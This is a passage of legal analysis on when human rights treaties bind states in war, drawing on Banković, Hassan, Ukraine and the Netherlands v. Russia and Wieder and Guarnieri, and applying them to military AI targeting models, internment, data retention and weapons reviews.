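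The UN Human Rights Committee began with a similar test for the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Its *General Comment 31* (2004) covers "anyone within the power or effective control" of a state, even outside its territory. Paragraph 63 of *General Comment 36* extends coverage to anyone whose enjoyment of the right to life the state controls. This includes people outside any area the state controls, if its military or other activities affect their right to life in a "direct and reasonably foreseeable manner".

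A pilot who bombs a house decides whether its residents live, even without controlling the street or holding them prisoner. The Committee's test would therefore cover most planned strikes, including those that follow from the army's ranked list (use 1). However, the text is not binding, and its paragraph 63 concerns only the right to life.

### From Banković to the invasion of Ukraine

The European Court took a much narrower view in *Banković* (2001). After a NATO aircraft bombed a television station in Belgrade in 1999, killing 16 people, victims and relatives brought a complaint against the NATO members that had joined the European Convention on Human Rights. The applicants argued that a state's duties should match its degree of control. The judges held that jurisdiction is primarily territorial and found none in this case. They did not accept that a state has jurisdiction over people simply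 because its act affects them.

*Al-Skeini* (2011) concerned the deaths of six Iraqi civilians in Basra in 2003. The Court held that, in those exceptional circumstances, people killed by British soldiers during security operations came within Britain's jurisdiction, because Britain, as an occupying power, had taken on responsibility for security there. Britain did not need to control the whole area for the Convention to apply. The Court also abandoned *Banković*'s premise that a state must owe all the Convention rights or none.

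In *Jaloud* (2014), the judges applied similar reasoning to a checkpoint under Dutch command, although the Netherlands was not an occupying power in Iraq. They found that the Netherlands exercised jurisdiction there for the purpose of asserting authority over people passing through. If soldiers scanned a driver's face at such a checkpoint, the driver could probably rely on the Convention to challenge the scan.

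In *Georgia v. Russia (II)* (2021), the Court did not extend this to open battle, holding that Russia had no jurisdiction over its military operations during the five days of active fighting in 2008. It reasoned that Russia controlled neither territory nor individuals while armies were fighting for control of the area "in a context of chaos". It also mentioned the large number of alleged victims and incidents and the difficulty of establishing what had happened.

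*The 2021 ECtHR Decision in Georgia v Russia (II)* objects that such arguments seem to rest on considerations outside the law. A claim may fail on the evidence because it is hard to prove who fired a shell, but that difficulty does not explain why the state that fired it had no duties. Balcerzak (2025), in *The War in Ukraine before the European Court of Human Rights*, similarly says that the Court did not clearly separate whether the Convention applies from whether the state violated it.

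The Court soon narrowed the exception. In a decision announced in January 2023, it held that Russia had jurisdiction over the downing of flight MH17, even though fighting was under way. Völkerrechtsblog's *Questions of Extraterritorial Jurisdiction in Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* notes that the missile came from territory held by separatists under Russia's control and decisive influence.

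### What the 2025 judgment changed

In *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*, the European Court of Human Rights looked beyond that single missile and held that people affected by Russian attacks across Ukraine between 2014 and September 2022 were within Russia's jurisdiction, even in places Russia never controlled. This holding was new, because most of these people had never been in Russian custody or near a Russian soldier.

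The judges give their reasons in paragraph 361. The attacks were extensive and strategically planned, which was "wholly at odds with any notion of chaos". Russia carried them out to take control of Ukrainian territory from Ukraine and keep it. By doing so, it "assumed a degree of responsibility" over the people affected. The judges linked this to their reasoning in *Al-Skeini* and *Jaloud*. Russia owed those people the rights relevant to their situation.

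Much of the older law survived. The judges recounted *Banković* without disapproving of it and distinguished *Georgia v. Russia (II)* (2021) on its facts. They did not adopt the Human Rights Law Centre's proposal to discard the 2021 approach as "unprincipled and unworkable" and find jurisdiction whenever a state's agent kills someone, near or far. They also did not accept the position of France and the United Kingdom, which *The Judgment in Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (Khachatryan, 2025) describes as limiting jurisdiction to territorial control or physical custody.

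Khachatryan thinks that launching and directing sustained, organised attacks is now enough for the Convention to apply. JURIST's *Dismantling the Chaos Exception* similarly concludes that any state launching calculated military operations may have to answer under the Convention. Both readings omit the aim of taking territory, which was part of the Court's central holding. A state that bombs a distant country's missile factories without seeking to hold territory there could argue that its case is closer to *Banković*. The Court also stressed how exceptional the invasion was, which would help a later court limit the ruling. Strasbourg Observers (2025) adds that the attacks the Court examined did not involve mutual bombing and shelling in a context of chaos.

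The distinction between the two cases is awkward because in 2021 the judges treated a struggle to control territory as part of the chaos that excluded jurisdiction, while in 2025 an attempt to take territory helped establish jurisdiction. Planning better explains the difference, but armies plan most large operations.

Targeting software would make it harder for a state to argue that the fighting was too chaotic for the Convention to apply. If a model had ranked targets for weeks, and officers had reviewed the list before the first strike, the records would show a good deal of planning. But they would not show an intention to take territory, so on a narrow reading the people on the list could still be outside the Convention.

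### The American position

The United States has not joined the European Convention, and it interprets the Covenant's reach much more narrowly than the UN Human Rights Committee does. Article 2 of the Covenant protects individuals "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The United States argues that "and" means both conditions must hold. Its delegation told the Committee in 2006 that this was the ordinary meaning of the words, and the US government's *Observations of the United States of America* (2015) restated this reading. On this view, people in Iran whom an American officer finds through Maven have no rights against the United States under the Covenant.

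The International Court of Justice rejected that reading of Article 2 in its 2004 opinion on the barrier in the West Bank. It thought the drafters wanted to stop people living abroad from claiming rights from their home state that their state of residence was responsible for. In the court's view, the drafters did not mean to free a state from its duties when it exercised jurisdiction abroad.

Some American government lawyers have had doubts too. In a 2010 memo made public in 2014, the State Department's legal adviser, Harold Koh, pointed out that under the position the United States had taken in 1995, the Covenant would not legally bar a state from torturing someone abroad, even a person under its total control. He concluded that the position was untenable, but the government kept it.

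The American argument is about treaties, and customary law does not have the same territorial clause. Just Security quotes the US military's 2018 Operational Law Handbook, which says that fundamental customary human rights law binds a state's forces at home and abroad. The ban on torture is the obvious example. It is far less clear that customary law contains a right to data privacy detailed enough to help someone whose photographs a model has analysed. Customary law also has no committee to hear that person's complaint.

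The dispute came up again over American strikes on boats, which had killed nearly 170 people by the time the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights held a hearing in March 2026, according to Common Dreams. A State Department spokesperson told The Intercept (2026) that the Commission "lacks the competence" to review the strikes, and the department also described them as outside "the human rights sphere". The Commission took a broader view of its role in 1999, when it held Cuba responsible for shooting down two small civilian planes in international airspace, although Cuba had neither arrested the people on board nor controlled the area.

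### A model on servers in another country

Remote computing spreads a single act over several countries. Suppose soldiers of state B use a model running on servers in state A to analyse the messages and movements of people in state C, and then use the results to choose targets. A lawyer has to consider the duties of A and B separately, because A only hosts the computing while B directs it.

If B occupies the part of C where these people live, it owes them the full range of human rights, wherever the servers are. If it neither occupies the area nor holds anyone there, they have little protection under the ordinary tests of control. The UN Human Rights Committee's test might cover a man whom the model ranks for a strike that evening, since B's use of the ranking directly and foreseeably threatens his life. It would hardly cover everyone whose messages the model searched to find him.

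*Wieder and Guarnieri v. United Kingdom* (2023) offers those people another argument. Joshua Wieder, who lived in Florida, and Claudio Guarnieri, who lived in Berlin, believed that British intelligence agencies might have collected their communications through bulk interception. A British tribunal refused to examine their complaints because they were outside the country. The European Court disagreed, holding that an interference with the privacy of communications takes place where the state intercepts, searches, examines and uses them. Because that happened in Britain, Britain had territorial jurisdiction, much as it would if police searched the London flat of someone on holiday in Spain.

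The Court could fairly easily extend this reasoning to a language model. An analyst who asks a model to find every message about a planned meeting is searching and examining those messages. It should not matter that no person reads most of them. In *Big Brother Watch* (2021), the Court had already held that the right to privacy applies at every stage of bulk interception, including automated selection, though the interference becomes more serious as the process goes on.

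One difficulty is that Wieder and Guarnieri complained about private communications that a state had itself intercepted, whereas a military model may use satellite images, public posts or records bought from a data broker. In some of those cases, the Court might find no interference with privacy, or a much less serious one.

The more serious difficulty is that Britain intercepted, searched and used the messages on its own soil. In the three-state example, the model examines the data in A, so B can argue that any interference happened abroad. If B's soldiers read and use the answers at a headquarters in B, the Court's reference to "use" supports jurisdiction there. If they send their queries from a ship or a base in C, the case for jurisdiction in B is much weaker. A cloud company may also move work between data centres to balance the load, and it would be strange if the rights of someone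 in C depended on which one was used. A test based on who directs the search would avoid this problem, but the Court has not adopted one.

State A does not search anyone's messages, so the main question is whether it must stop B from misusing computers on A's territory. Paragraph 22 of the UN Human Rights Committee's General Comment 36 suggests that it sometimes must. The Committee says states must take appropriate measures to ensure that activities even partly on their territory respect the right to life, if those activities have a direct and reasonably foreseeable impact on that right abroad. This includes the activities of companies based on their territory.

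A case about David Hicks, an Australian whom the United States held at Guantánamo Bay, supports the opposite conclusion. The UN Human Rights Committee found that Australia had some influence over his treatment, but that this did not amount to "power or effective control". State A could argue that it, too, has only some influence over B's army. But Hicks was in a place the United States controlled, while the servers are on A's own territory.

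German courts have heard a closely parallel case. American drone pilots in the United States sent signals to aircraft over Yemen through a relay station at Ramstein, in Germany, because the Earth's curvature made direct control impossible, according to German Practice in International Law's *Federal Administrative Court rules that the United States may continue to use* (2021). Members of the bin Ali Jaber family, who had lost relatives in a 2012 strike, asked the courts to make Germany act. *No responsibility, no consequences*, by ECCHR, the human rights group that supported the family, reports that an appeal court in Münster partly agreed in 2019. The Federal Administrative Court overturned that ruling in 2020, finding that the government had taken sufficient diplomatic steps.

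The Federal Constitutional Court dismissed the family's complaint in July 2025, but accepted that Germany can have a duty to protect people abroad from another state. According to DW's *US drone war* (2025), the duty requires both a sufficient link to German state authority and a serious risk of systematic violations of the relevant international law. The judges did not find such a risk on the facts and left the government considerable leeway.

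This was a ruling on Germany's constitution, so it does not settle what a human rights treaty requires of state A, but it does suggest how a national court might approach a data centre. A server that produces a target list contributes more to a strike than a station that passes on a signal, so the link to A could be closer than the link to Germany was at Ramstein. Evidence of systematic violations would be harder to find, because A may be unable to see B's queries. Even a claimant whose argument succeeded might gain little. In a case on arms exports to Israel, the same court held that the state's duty to protect generally does not give individuals a right to a specific measure, as ECCHR's *German Federal Constitutional Court dismisses constitutional complaint against arms exports to Israel* (2026) reports.

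### Protected when analysed, but perhaps not when attacked

Under these rulings, a person could have rights against a state during only part of its operation. Suppose B has joined the European Convention, and its analysts at a headquarters in B use the model to search the intercepted messages of a man in C. Under *Wieder and Guarnieri*, he has a right to privacy against them. B's aircraft then kill him in a short bombing campaign that has no territorial aim. On a narrow reading of the 2025 judgment, his family could complain about the search but not about his death.

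Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a person abroad can be protected against a strike but not against surveillance. The UN Human Rights Committee's test protects the person's life once a state plans to strike them. If the state only uses the model to profile them, even for years, they must rely on the older test, which requires the state to have power or effective control over them. That test would be hard to meet when the analysis is done remotely. The Committee told the United States in 2014 that surveillance must respect privacy wherever the people being watched are, but it has not set out a full test of jurisdiction for such cases.

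A Grand Chamber ruling could close the gap over attacks for parties to the European Convention. The Court would need to hold that a state has jurisdiction over anyone its agents deliberately target, whether or not the state wants territory, and so overrule *Banković* and what remains of the chaos exception. The Human Rights Law Centre proposed much the same rule in its submissions before the 2025 judgment and suggested adapting it to other rights. To cover remote analysis, the Court would also have to hold that a state interferes with privacy when its agents direct a search, wherever the agents and servers are. Neither ruling would bind the United States. Britain has warned that a broader approach would expose battlefield decisions to unlimited review, so some governments would resist.

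## Where the views give different answers: killing, detention and personal data

Human rights treaties do not protect people outside a state's jurisdiction, so the first three views differ little for them. For people within the state's jurisdiction, the choice of view can determine whether an attack or a detention is lawful.

Suppose fighting has broken out again in a region that the invented state occupies. The army uses its general-purpose model to search the records of 100,000 residents for enemy fighters. There are 500 fighters among the residents. The model flags 95% of the fighters and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else.

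It therefore flags 475 fighters (95% of 500) and 1,990 civilians (2% of 99,500). Only about 19% of the 2,465 people on the list are fighters, because civilians outnumber fighters so heavily that 2% of the civilians is a bigger group than 95% of the fighters. A vendor could truthfully advertise the model as 98% accurate, because it classifies 97,985 of the 100,000 residents correctly.

The flag still raises the chance that a resident is a fighter from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 5. A second check with the same error rates would raise this to about 92%, but only if its mistakes were independent of the model's. An analyst who rereads the phone records the model used will probably repeat some of its mistakes.

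The army could use the list to attack people, to intern them or to stop them for a check. The table applies to a state that has joined the main treaties, including the European Convention on Human Rights, and has not derogated. It shows the version of the priority view in which humanitarian law completely displaces human rights law.

| What the army does | Humanitarian law first | Both at once | The activity decides |
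|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks someone because of the flag alone | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Attacks a confirmed fighter who is asleep | Lawful | Lawful under the Covenant, unsettled under the European Convention | Depends on whether the rules on fighting lead, or policing rules because the army controls the area |
| Interns someone because of the flag alone | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful |
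| Interns someone after finding an imperative security reason | Lawful, with the Geneva appeal and review | Lawful if the review is also prompt, impartial and fair | Much the same as "both at once" |
| Stops someone to check who they are | Lawful as a security measure | Lawful if clear rules authorise and limit it | Same as "both at once" |
| Keeps the person's face scan and phone data | No specific limit | Lawful only under rules on storage, access and deletion | Same as "both at once" |

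### Killing

Humanitarian law sets no percentage of certainty for either the presumption that a person is a civilian in case of doubt or the duty to verify a target. When Britain joined Additional Protocol I, it said that the presumption applied only if substantial doubt remained after an assessment. The presumption applies here even on that reading, because four out of five people on the list are civilians. An officer who attacks people on the list without further checks breaches humanitarian law, and therefore also violates their right to life on any view that still applies that right.

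To check a person the model has flagged as a target, the officer needs evidence that the model did not use, such as a sighting of that person with an armed unit. In its submission in *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*, the Human Rights Law Centre argued that an honest and reasonable mistake about a target should not violate the right to life if the attackers had taken all feasible steps to verify the target (summarised in paragraphs 412 to 424 of the European Court of Human Rights' 2025 judgment). An army that knows its model wrongly flags 2% of civilians would find it hard to call such a mistake reasonable if nobody had checked the flag.

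Suppose officers have confirmed that one man on the list is an enemy soldier, and he is asleep in a house with no civilians nearby. Humanitarian law allows the army to kill him, and the Covenant can allow it too, because it bans only "arbitrary" killing. Article 2 of the European Convention does not allow it, at least on its wording, because force must be "absolutely necessary" for one of the listed purposes, and killing a sleeping soldier in a war between states serves none of them.

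The Convention provides for war in Article 15(2), which forbids states to derogate from the right to life "except in respect of deaths resulting from lawful acts of war". A state that derogates on this ground can defend a killing by showing that it complied with humanitarian law. According to the Centre, the drafters included the clause because the rules on fighting did not fit the rigid wording of Article 2.

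But the Centre pointed out that no state has ever used the clause. If judges insisted on a formal derogation, almost any killing of an enemy soldier who posed no immediate threat would violate the Convention, even if the soldier belonged to an invading army. The Centre suggested that judges could instead read an exception for lawful acts of war into Article 2, which would then work much like the Covenant, though it admitted that this meant "a significant departure" from the text. Both Ukraine and Russia could have relied on such an exception.

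The Centre's version would still protect civilians quite strongly. If the strike on the sleeping soldier killed a neighbour whose death the state could have avoided by a feasible precaution, such as waiting an hour, the state would violate Article 2 even if the attack was otherwise proportionate. The Geneva Academy proposed instead that if a state had in practice derogated without announcing it, the Court should hold it responsible for failing to give the notice that Article 15(3) requires.

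The European Court of Human Rights chose none of these solutions. In paragraph 747 of the 2025 judgment, it said the question of how to treat lawful killings when a state has not derogated did not arise, because it was examining only alleged breaches of humanitarian law. It is therefore still unsettled how the Convention applies to the officer who approves the strike on the sleeping soldier, even though the model was right about him and the officer checked.

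The judgment gives more guidance on evidence. Because there were credible reports of unlawful attacks, the Court placed the burden on Russia to show that its attacks complied with humanitarian law. It listed evidence that Russia could have supplied, including records of targeting decisions, instructions to troops and precautions. A state that relied on a model would presumably also have to supply the model's known error rates and a record of what officers checked before each strike. States now have less reason to withhold such records as secret, because the Court has had a special procedure for highly sensitive documents since September 2023.

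### Detention

The two bodies of law also seem to conflict over internment, holding people for security reasons without charging them with a crime. The Geneva Conventions allow an occupier to intern civilians and an army to hold enemy soldiers as prisoners of war until the fighting ends. Article 5 of the European Convention permits detention on six grounds, and internment is not one of them. The closest ground is arrest on reasonable suspicion of an offence, but enemy soldiers commit no offence merely by fighting.

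The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Hassan v. the United Kingdom* (2014) concerned a mistake that a targeting model could easily make. In April 2003, British soldiers went to a house in southern Iraq to arrest a general in the Ba'ath Party's own army. He had fled. They found his younger brother, Tarek Hassan, on the roof with an AK-47, and found more weapons and intelligence documents inside. They took him to a detention camp. After two interviews, interrogators concluded that he was a civilian and a victim of mistaken identity, and cleared him for release less than 38 hours after he arrived. He probably left the camp about a week later.

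Britain had not derogated, but it argued that humanitarian law displaced or at least modified Article 5 in active fighting abroad. The judges rejected complete displacement, which Stubbins Bates considers significant, but accepted that humanitarian law modified the article. They noted that states did not derogate when they held people under the Geneva Conventions in international conflicts, and treated this practice as evidence of what the states had agreed to. They concluded that the six grounds "should be accommodated, as far as possible" with the detention of prisoners of war and of civilians who pose a security risk.

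The European Court of Human Rights attached the conditions that the conflict be international, that the state specifically rely on humanitarian law in court, and that the detention comply with that law and not be arbitrary. An impartial body, which need not be a court, must review the detention under a fair procedure shortly after the capture and at frequent intervals after that. The judges found no violation in Hassan's case. Because the army had released him within days, they did not decide whether two interviews were an adequate safeguard.

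Four judges dissented. In an opinion by Judge Spano, they said that the two sets of rules could not be reconciled on these facts and that Britain should have derogated. They thought that states do not derogate for wars abroad because governments believe the Convention does not apply there, and that the majority had misunderstood this. They also objected to using state practice to reduce a right that the treaty protects with a closed list of exceptions. The dissenters have the better argument on the text, because adding a seventh ground for detention to a list of six is hard to describe as interpretation. But the majority's solution gives detainees a review that the Court can examine, which probably protects them better than a ruling that governments would ignore.

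It is also still the law. In 2025 the European Court of Human Rights referred to an "apparent conflict" between internment and Article 5, but did not need to address it because Russia had not shown that its detentions complied even with the Geneva rules.

*Hassan* gives only limited support for detaining people on the screening list. The judges accepted the capture because the soldiers had reason to believe that Hassan might be a combatant or a threat, and they could point to a rifle, other weapons and documents. A flag with a 19% chance of being right might justify holding someone briefly for an interview, although no court has considered this. Such a flag cannot show that months of internment are imperative for security. Interviewing each of the 2,465 people on the list twice would take 4,930 interviews. At 50 a day, the army would need more than three months, which is far too long for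 a safeguard that has to work shortly after capture.

The Geneva rules that the Court relied on in *Hassan* cover only international conflicts. For conflicts with armed groups, the treaties regulate how a state must treat detainees but do not expressly give it the power to detain them. Lord Sumption, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, explained that governments left out that power because they feared giving rebels the same legal standing as soldiers.

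That gap became important after British forces captured Serdar Mohammed in Afghanistan in April 2010. The British government said he was a senior Taliban commander. The NATO-led force's policy was to release detainees or hand them over within 96 hours, but the British held him for more than three months. They questioned him for the first few weeks, then kept him because the Afghan authorities had no capacity to take him. Praz and Scozia's *United Kingdom, The Case of Serdar Mohammed* reproduces parts of the Court of Appeal's 2015 ruling. The court held that humanitarian law gave no authority to detain people in such a conflict, and therefore refused to extend *Hassan* to it.

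The UK Supreme Court's *Abd Ali Hameed Al-Waheed (Appellant) v Ministry of Defence (Respondent)* (2017), which decided Mohammed's case together with one from Iraq, found the authority to detain in UN Security Council resolutions. By seven votes to two, the judges held that the resolutions had implicitly allowed British forces to detain people for longer than 96 hours if this was necessary for imperative reasons of security. The majority read Article 5 as allowing this power, as in *Hassan*, and did not decide whether customary law also provides one. Lord Reed, dissenting, thought that the resolutions could not authorise detention beyond Article 5's six grounds and that *Hassan* applied only where the Third and Fourth Geneva Conventions did.

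The government still lost on procedure, because the UK Supreme Court held that the reviews of Mohammed's detention were not independent and gave him no chance to take part. If the invented state used its model against rebels at home, with no Security Council resolution, it would need a power to detain under its own law. If that power went beyond the six grounds, the state would be much safer if it also derogated.

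Most of the judges also held that the army could not detain someone solely to obtain intelligence. A model that analyses phone contacts will tend to flag fighters' relatives and friends, who may know a good deal but pose no threat. The first person to interview Hassan wrote that Hassan seemed innocent but might help with information about others. A commander could easily mistake such people for threats if a model flagged them.

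### A police stop and the data it leaves behind

The same list looks much better as a basis for checkpoint stops. To find 475 fighters, the army would have to check about 95,000 residents at random, but only 2,465 people from the list. The 1,990 people stopped by mistake lose a few minutes if the soldiers behave properly, and all three views allow a brief identity check on this basis.

To arrest someone for a crime, the police need reasonable suspicion of an offence. The model was used to identify fighters, and even a correct flag does not by itself give the police that suspicion, because an enemy soldier may lawfully fight.

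The views differ more over what happens during the stop. The Fourth Geneva Convention lets an occupier take necessary measures of control and security, and under complete displacement that is almost the only rule that applies. Under the European Convention, a compulsory search, the seizure of a phone and the storage of personal data each interfere with private life, so each needs a clear basis in law. The European Court of Human Rights added that the need for safeguards is greater when a state processes data automatically, especially for police purposes.

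Russia's "filtration" of Ukrainian civilians closely resembled the invented case. Officials took people's phones and passcodes, read their messages, downloaded their contacts, and recorded their faces, fingerprints and palm prints. They did this to nearly everyone who wanted to leave or move around occupied territory, including children as young as fourteen. Russia's ambassador told the UN Security Council that looking for fighters in this way was "normal practice for any army around the world".

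The European Court of Human Rights replied that the measures went far beyond looking for fighters. It also held that Russia still needed clear legislation, even though humanitarian law had no rules on the subject. That legislation must cover how long officials keep the data, what they use it for, who else may see it and when they must destroy it.

Humanitarian law does contain some rules on data, but they mostly require armies to record and share it. An army must keep details of its prisoners and pass them on, so that prisoners do not disappear and their families can find out what has happened to them. This duty was not meant to protect prisoners from a state that knows too much about them. In Iraq, according to the European Court of Human Rights, staff at the camp sent prisoners' details to a bureau in London, which uploaded them to a secure website of the International Committee of the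 Red Cross. Hassan's details did not reach the Committee until late July 2003, more than two months after he had probably left the camp, because the bureau was updating its computer system.

Asaf Lubin, a legal scholar who works on privacy in war, has argued that the duty to take constant care to spare civilians can also cover harm to their digital rights. If other lawyers accepted this, even someone who gave humanitarian law complete priority would have to consider privacy when an army built a targeting database. The wording gives the argument some support, since "constant care" is broad and not expressly limited to preventing death and injury. But the duty applies to military operations, so it would be hard to apply it to a civilian ministry that reuses the database years after the war.

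### From the war to an airport

Suppose the war ends and the state withdraws from the region. The army gives its 100,000 records, with the flags still attached, to the interior ministry, which uses them to train a model for screening passengers at airports.

Humanitarian law now has little relevance, because screening holidaymakers has no link to the old conflict. Human rights law applies again when the ministry receives, stores and trains on the data, so the ministry needs its own legal basis and safeguards. The people in the records live abroad, but the ministry is handling their data at home, so the reasoning in *Wieder and Guarnieri*, the British interception case, might bring them within the state's jurisdiction. However, that case was about private messages, not face scans.

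Lawyers on all sides could agree on this, since even complete displacement of human rights law ends with the war. They would still disagree about the original collection. If human rights law did not apply during the occupation, the army broke no privacy rule when it scanned the residents, and the ministry starts with lawfully collected data. If it did apply and the army had no proper rules, the collection was unlawful, and it is hard to see how giving the data to another part of the same government could fix that.

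The trained model is a less clear case. If an official can show it a face and get back the name of someone from the region, the state is in effect still storing that person's data. If the model has learned only general patterns, a former resident would find it much harder to show that the state is still interfering with their privacy. Deleting the original records would help only in the second case, because in the first the names and faces would remain in the model.

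The army's mistakes would also affect screening at the airport. About 81% of the flags are wrong. During the war, officers were supposed to treat a flag as a reason to check, and they may well have cleared most of the 1,990 civilians. But unless someone corrected the records, the ministry's model would be trained on the flags as if they were all correct. If the wrongly flagged people tended to come from one district or share a dialect, the new model could treat those traits as signs of danger. It might flag a passenger who was never in the occupied region and whose data the army never held. That passenger could complain of discrimination, but would first have to find out why the airport kept stopping them.

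### Conflicts that interpretation cannot resolve

In *A norm conflict perspective*, Milanovic warns that no legal technique can resolve some conflicts between rules, because the rules' texts, purposes and values are so incompatible that only a political decision can settle them. He gives three possible examples: targeted killings, preventive detention for security, and a state's duties to protect and provide for people under occupation.

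*Hassan* tests this claim, because the Court found a way to reconcile Article 5 with internment five years after Milanovic had listed preventive detention among the hard cases. A final court can settle a conflict in practice even if its reasoning is weak, and European armies have been able to plan on the basis of *Hassan* since 2014. Milanovic's supporters can say, largely fairly, that the four dissenters were right and that the majority changed the treaty while claiming to interpret it. His claim therefore describes what honest interpretation can achieve better than it predicts what judges will do.

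For the sleeping soldier, the state could settle most of the problem by derogating under Article 15(2), as Nakashidze suggests. The derogation would not excuse an attack based on the flag alone, since that would not be a lawful act of war. A state also may not be able to derogate for a war abroad, because Article 15 requires a war or other emergency "threatening the life of the nation", and a government that has sent troops to a distant country may struggle to argue that its own nation is at risk. The Human Rights Law Centre noted that no state had tried this, but did not think that proved it impossible.

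Without a derogation, the Court can settle the question only in a case where the killing complied with humanitarian law and the state defended it on that ground. It might then interpret Article 2 in light of humanitarian law, as it did with Article 5 in *Hassan*. States could also amend the Convention, but most assume that the Court will accommodate ordinary combat, so they have had little reason to renegotiate the right to life.

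The legal basis for detention in conflicts with armed groups could be national legislation with a derogation, a Security Council resolution or a new treaty. States largely agree that armies may detain fighters. Lord Sumption noted that a 2015 Red Cross and Red Crescent conference agreed by consensus that states have this power in all forms of armed conflict. But states disagree about its limits, the safeguards and whether armed groups should have any similar power. A treaty would have to answer the last question, which is probably why governments have preferred resolutions and their own laws.

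Human rights law requires clear legislation to govern the face scans, but the law of occupation generally requires an occupier to leave local law as it is. The Fourth Geneva Convention reduces this conflict by allowing the occupier to make rules that are essential to its security. That exception could cover rules limiting the occupier's own use of the scans, but probably not a complete new data protection code for local shops and schools.

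A derogation is much less useful for data than for killing. A state could not use a wartime derogation from the right to privacy to justify an airport model years later. Ordinary legislation could deal with that reuse by requiring the army to delete the scans when the security reason ends, or to correct the flags before sharing them. Only a treaty rule on wartime data would persuade those who believe that humanitarian law alone governs the original collection.

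## What must be checked when a model changes use

The airport model in the last example repeated the army's mistakes because nobody corrected the flags before the ministry trained on them. International and EU law do require some checks when an AI tool moves between military and civilian use, but the checks depend on the direction of the move. An army that adopts a civilian model may have to carry out a weapons review, which is a legal check of new weapons and ways of fighting. In the European Union, a police force or hospital that adopts a military system has to make it comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, which didn't apply while only armies used the system.

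### How a weapons review works

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each state party to review any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" that it studies, develops, acquires or adopts. Broadly, "means" covers weapons and the equipment with which forces attack, and "method" covers how forces use them. The state must decide whether using the item would break international law in some or all circumstances. It cannot leave this decision to the company that sells it.

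States choose their own procedures, but military lawyers generally take these steps:

1. They describe the item and how forces expect to use it. They do not have to imagine every possible misuse.
2. They check whether a treaty the state has joined bans or restricts that type of weapon, as treaties do for chemical weapons and blinding lasers.
3. They ask whether it would cause unnecessary suffering or severe environmental damage, and whether forces can aim it at a military objective and limit its effects.
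4. They check any other international law that binds the state.
5. They approve the item, reject it, or approve it with conditions on its use.

For a model that ranks suspected fighters (use 1), most of these questions are easy. No treaty bans ranking people, and a list does not itself injure anyone. The difficult question is whether an army using the list could direct its attacks at fighters. In the earlier example, only about 19% of the people the model flagged were fighters, so reviewers could approve the model only as a source of leads, and only if officers confirm each person's status from other evidence before any attack.

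Lawyers will disagree about the fourth step if they disagree about whether human rights law continues to apply in war. Those who think it does would include the right to life in the review, and perhaps privacy, while those who think humanitarian law displaces it completely would leave both out.

A review depends on the quality of the tests behind it. Human Rights Watch argues that armies are putting AI into use before anyone can test it reliably and independently, which leaves their lawyers short of information. Engineers find it hard to prove mathematically how such systems will behave, so they rely on simulations and field trials, which provide incomplete evidence. Data from one conflict may also be unreliable for predicting how a system will behave in another. Outsiders can rarely check whether this criticism applies to a particular system. Only a minority of the treaty's parties have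 said they review weapons systematically, and they seldom publish the results.

### Whether software that suggests targets needs a review

Lawyers disagree about whether a decision-support system is a "means or method of warfare". On a narrow reading it is not, because the system itself injures nobody. An officer chooses the target, and a pilot attacks it with a bomb that lawyers have already reviewed. On this reading, the software is more like a map or a radio. The practical advantage is that lawyers don't have to review every spreadsheet and weather forecast that contributes to an attack.

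On a broader reading, the word "method" covers software that changes how an army fights. In 2025, British forces tested Project ASGARD, a prototype digital targeting system, during a NATO exercise in Estonia. According to Human Rights Watch, its promoters said it could cut the time needed to find and attack a target from hours or days to minutes. An army that can do this fights differently, even if a person still approves each attack.

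Human Rights Watch also warns against treating AI as a single "weapon" and regulating it in isolation, because its effects depend on the data and other systems around it. That is a good reason to review the whole targeting process instead of the model. The broader reading is much more convincing for software that identifies or ranks targets than for software that orders fuel, because targeting mistakes directly affect whether an attack hits a fighter or a civilian.

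The choice matters less because the duty to verify targets applies in any case. Officers who use a model without knowing its error rate will struggle to show that they did everything feasible to verify the target. But that duty applies when they plan an attack, while a review should take place before they receive the system.

It is harder to decide when to carry out a weapons review for a general-purpose model. If a ministry buys a model for its paperwork, there is no weapon to review. If staff connect it to a targeting platform a year later, the army has arguably adopted a new means of warfare without a new purchase. Military lawyers may never hear about it unless the ministry requires staff to tell them before making such a connection.

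### New versions, fine-tuning and new tasks

The ICRC's 2006 guide to weapons reviews calls for a new review when a state modifies a weapon it has already approved. Software changes far more often than most weapons, and an update that looks like an improvement can make a targeting model worse for the army's purpose.

Suppose that after an update, the invented state's model flags 97% of fighters instead of 95%, but wrongly flags 3% of civilians instead of 2%. Among 100,000 residents, 500 of them fighters, it now flags 485 fighters and 2,985 civilians. The share of flagged people who are fighters drops from about 19% to 14%. The supplier could truthfully advertise the new version as better at finding fighters, but officers would have about a thousand more civilians to rule out.

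Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on selected examples, can have similar effects. If an army fine-tunes a model on reports from one region, the model may become better there and worse elsewhere. A new task can require a new review even if the model has not changed. If lawyers approved a model for finding radar stations, the tests from that review show almost nothing about how well it tells fighters from civilians.

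Armies could hardly repeat a full review for every update. It would be more practical for reviewers to approve certain tasks and places and set maximum error rates. Engineers would then test each new version against those limits, and lawyers would review it again if it failed or if officers wanted to use it for something else. When the Pentagon replaced Claude in Maven with other companies' models, for example, tests of Claude could not show how often the replacements made mistakes.

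EU law has a similar idea for civilian systems. The AI Act, as marked up in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The European Commission says such a change may require a new assessment.

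The EU's computing-power test for modified general-purpose models would suit weapons reviews badly, because an army could fine-tune a model for targeting with a tiny fraction of the threshold. According to BDO's *Navigating the AI Act*, a company that modifies such a model becomes its provider, with the legal duties that brings, if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

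### Human rights law and American policy

Paragraph 65 of the UN Human Rights Committee's General Comment 36 extends the duty to consider the right to life to states that deploy, use, sell or buy existing weapons, whereas Article 36 covers only new ones. The Committee adds that states should not develop or operate autonomous weapons, in war or in peace, unless they have established that using them complies with the right to life and other international law.

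Paragraph 65 of the Human Rights Committee's General Comment No. 36 does not settle whether decision-support software is a means of warfare. The paragraph is not binding, but it interprets the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the United States has ratified. The United States has not ratified Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions.

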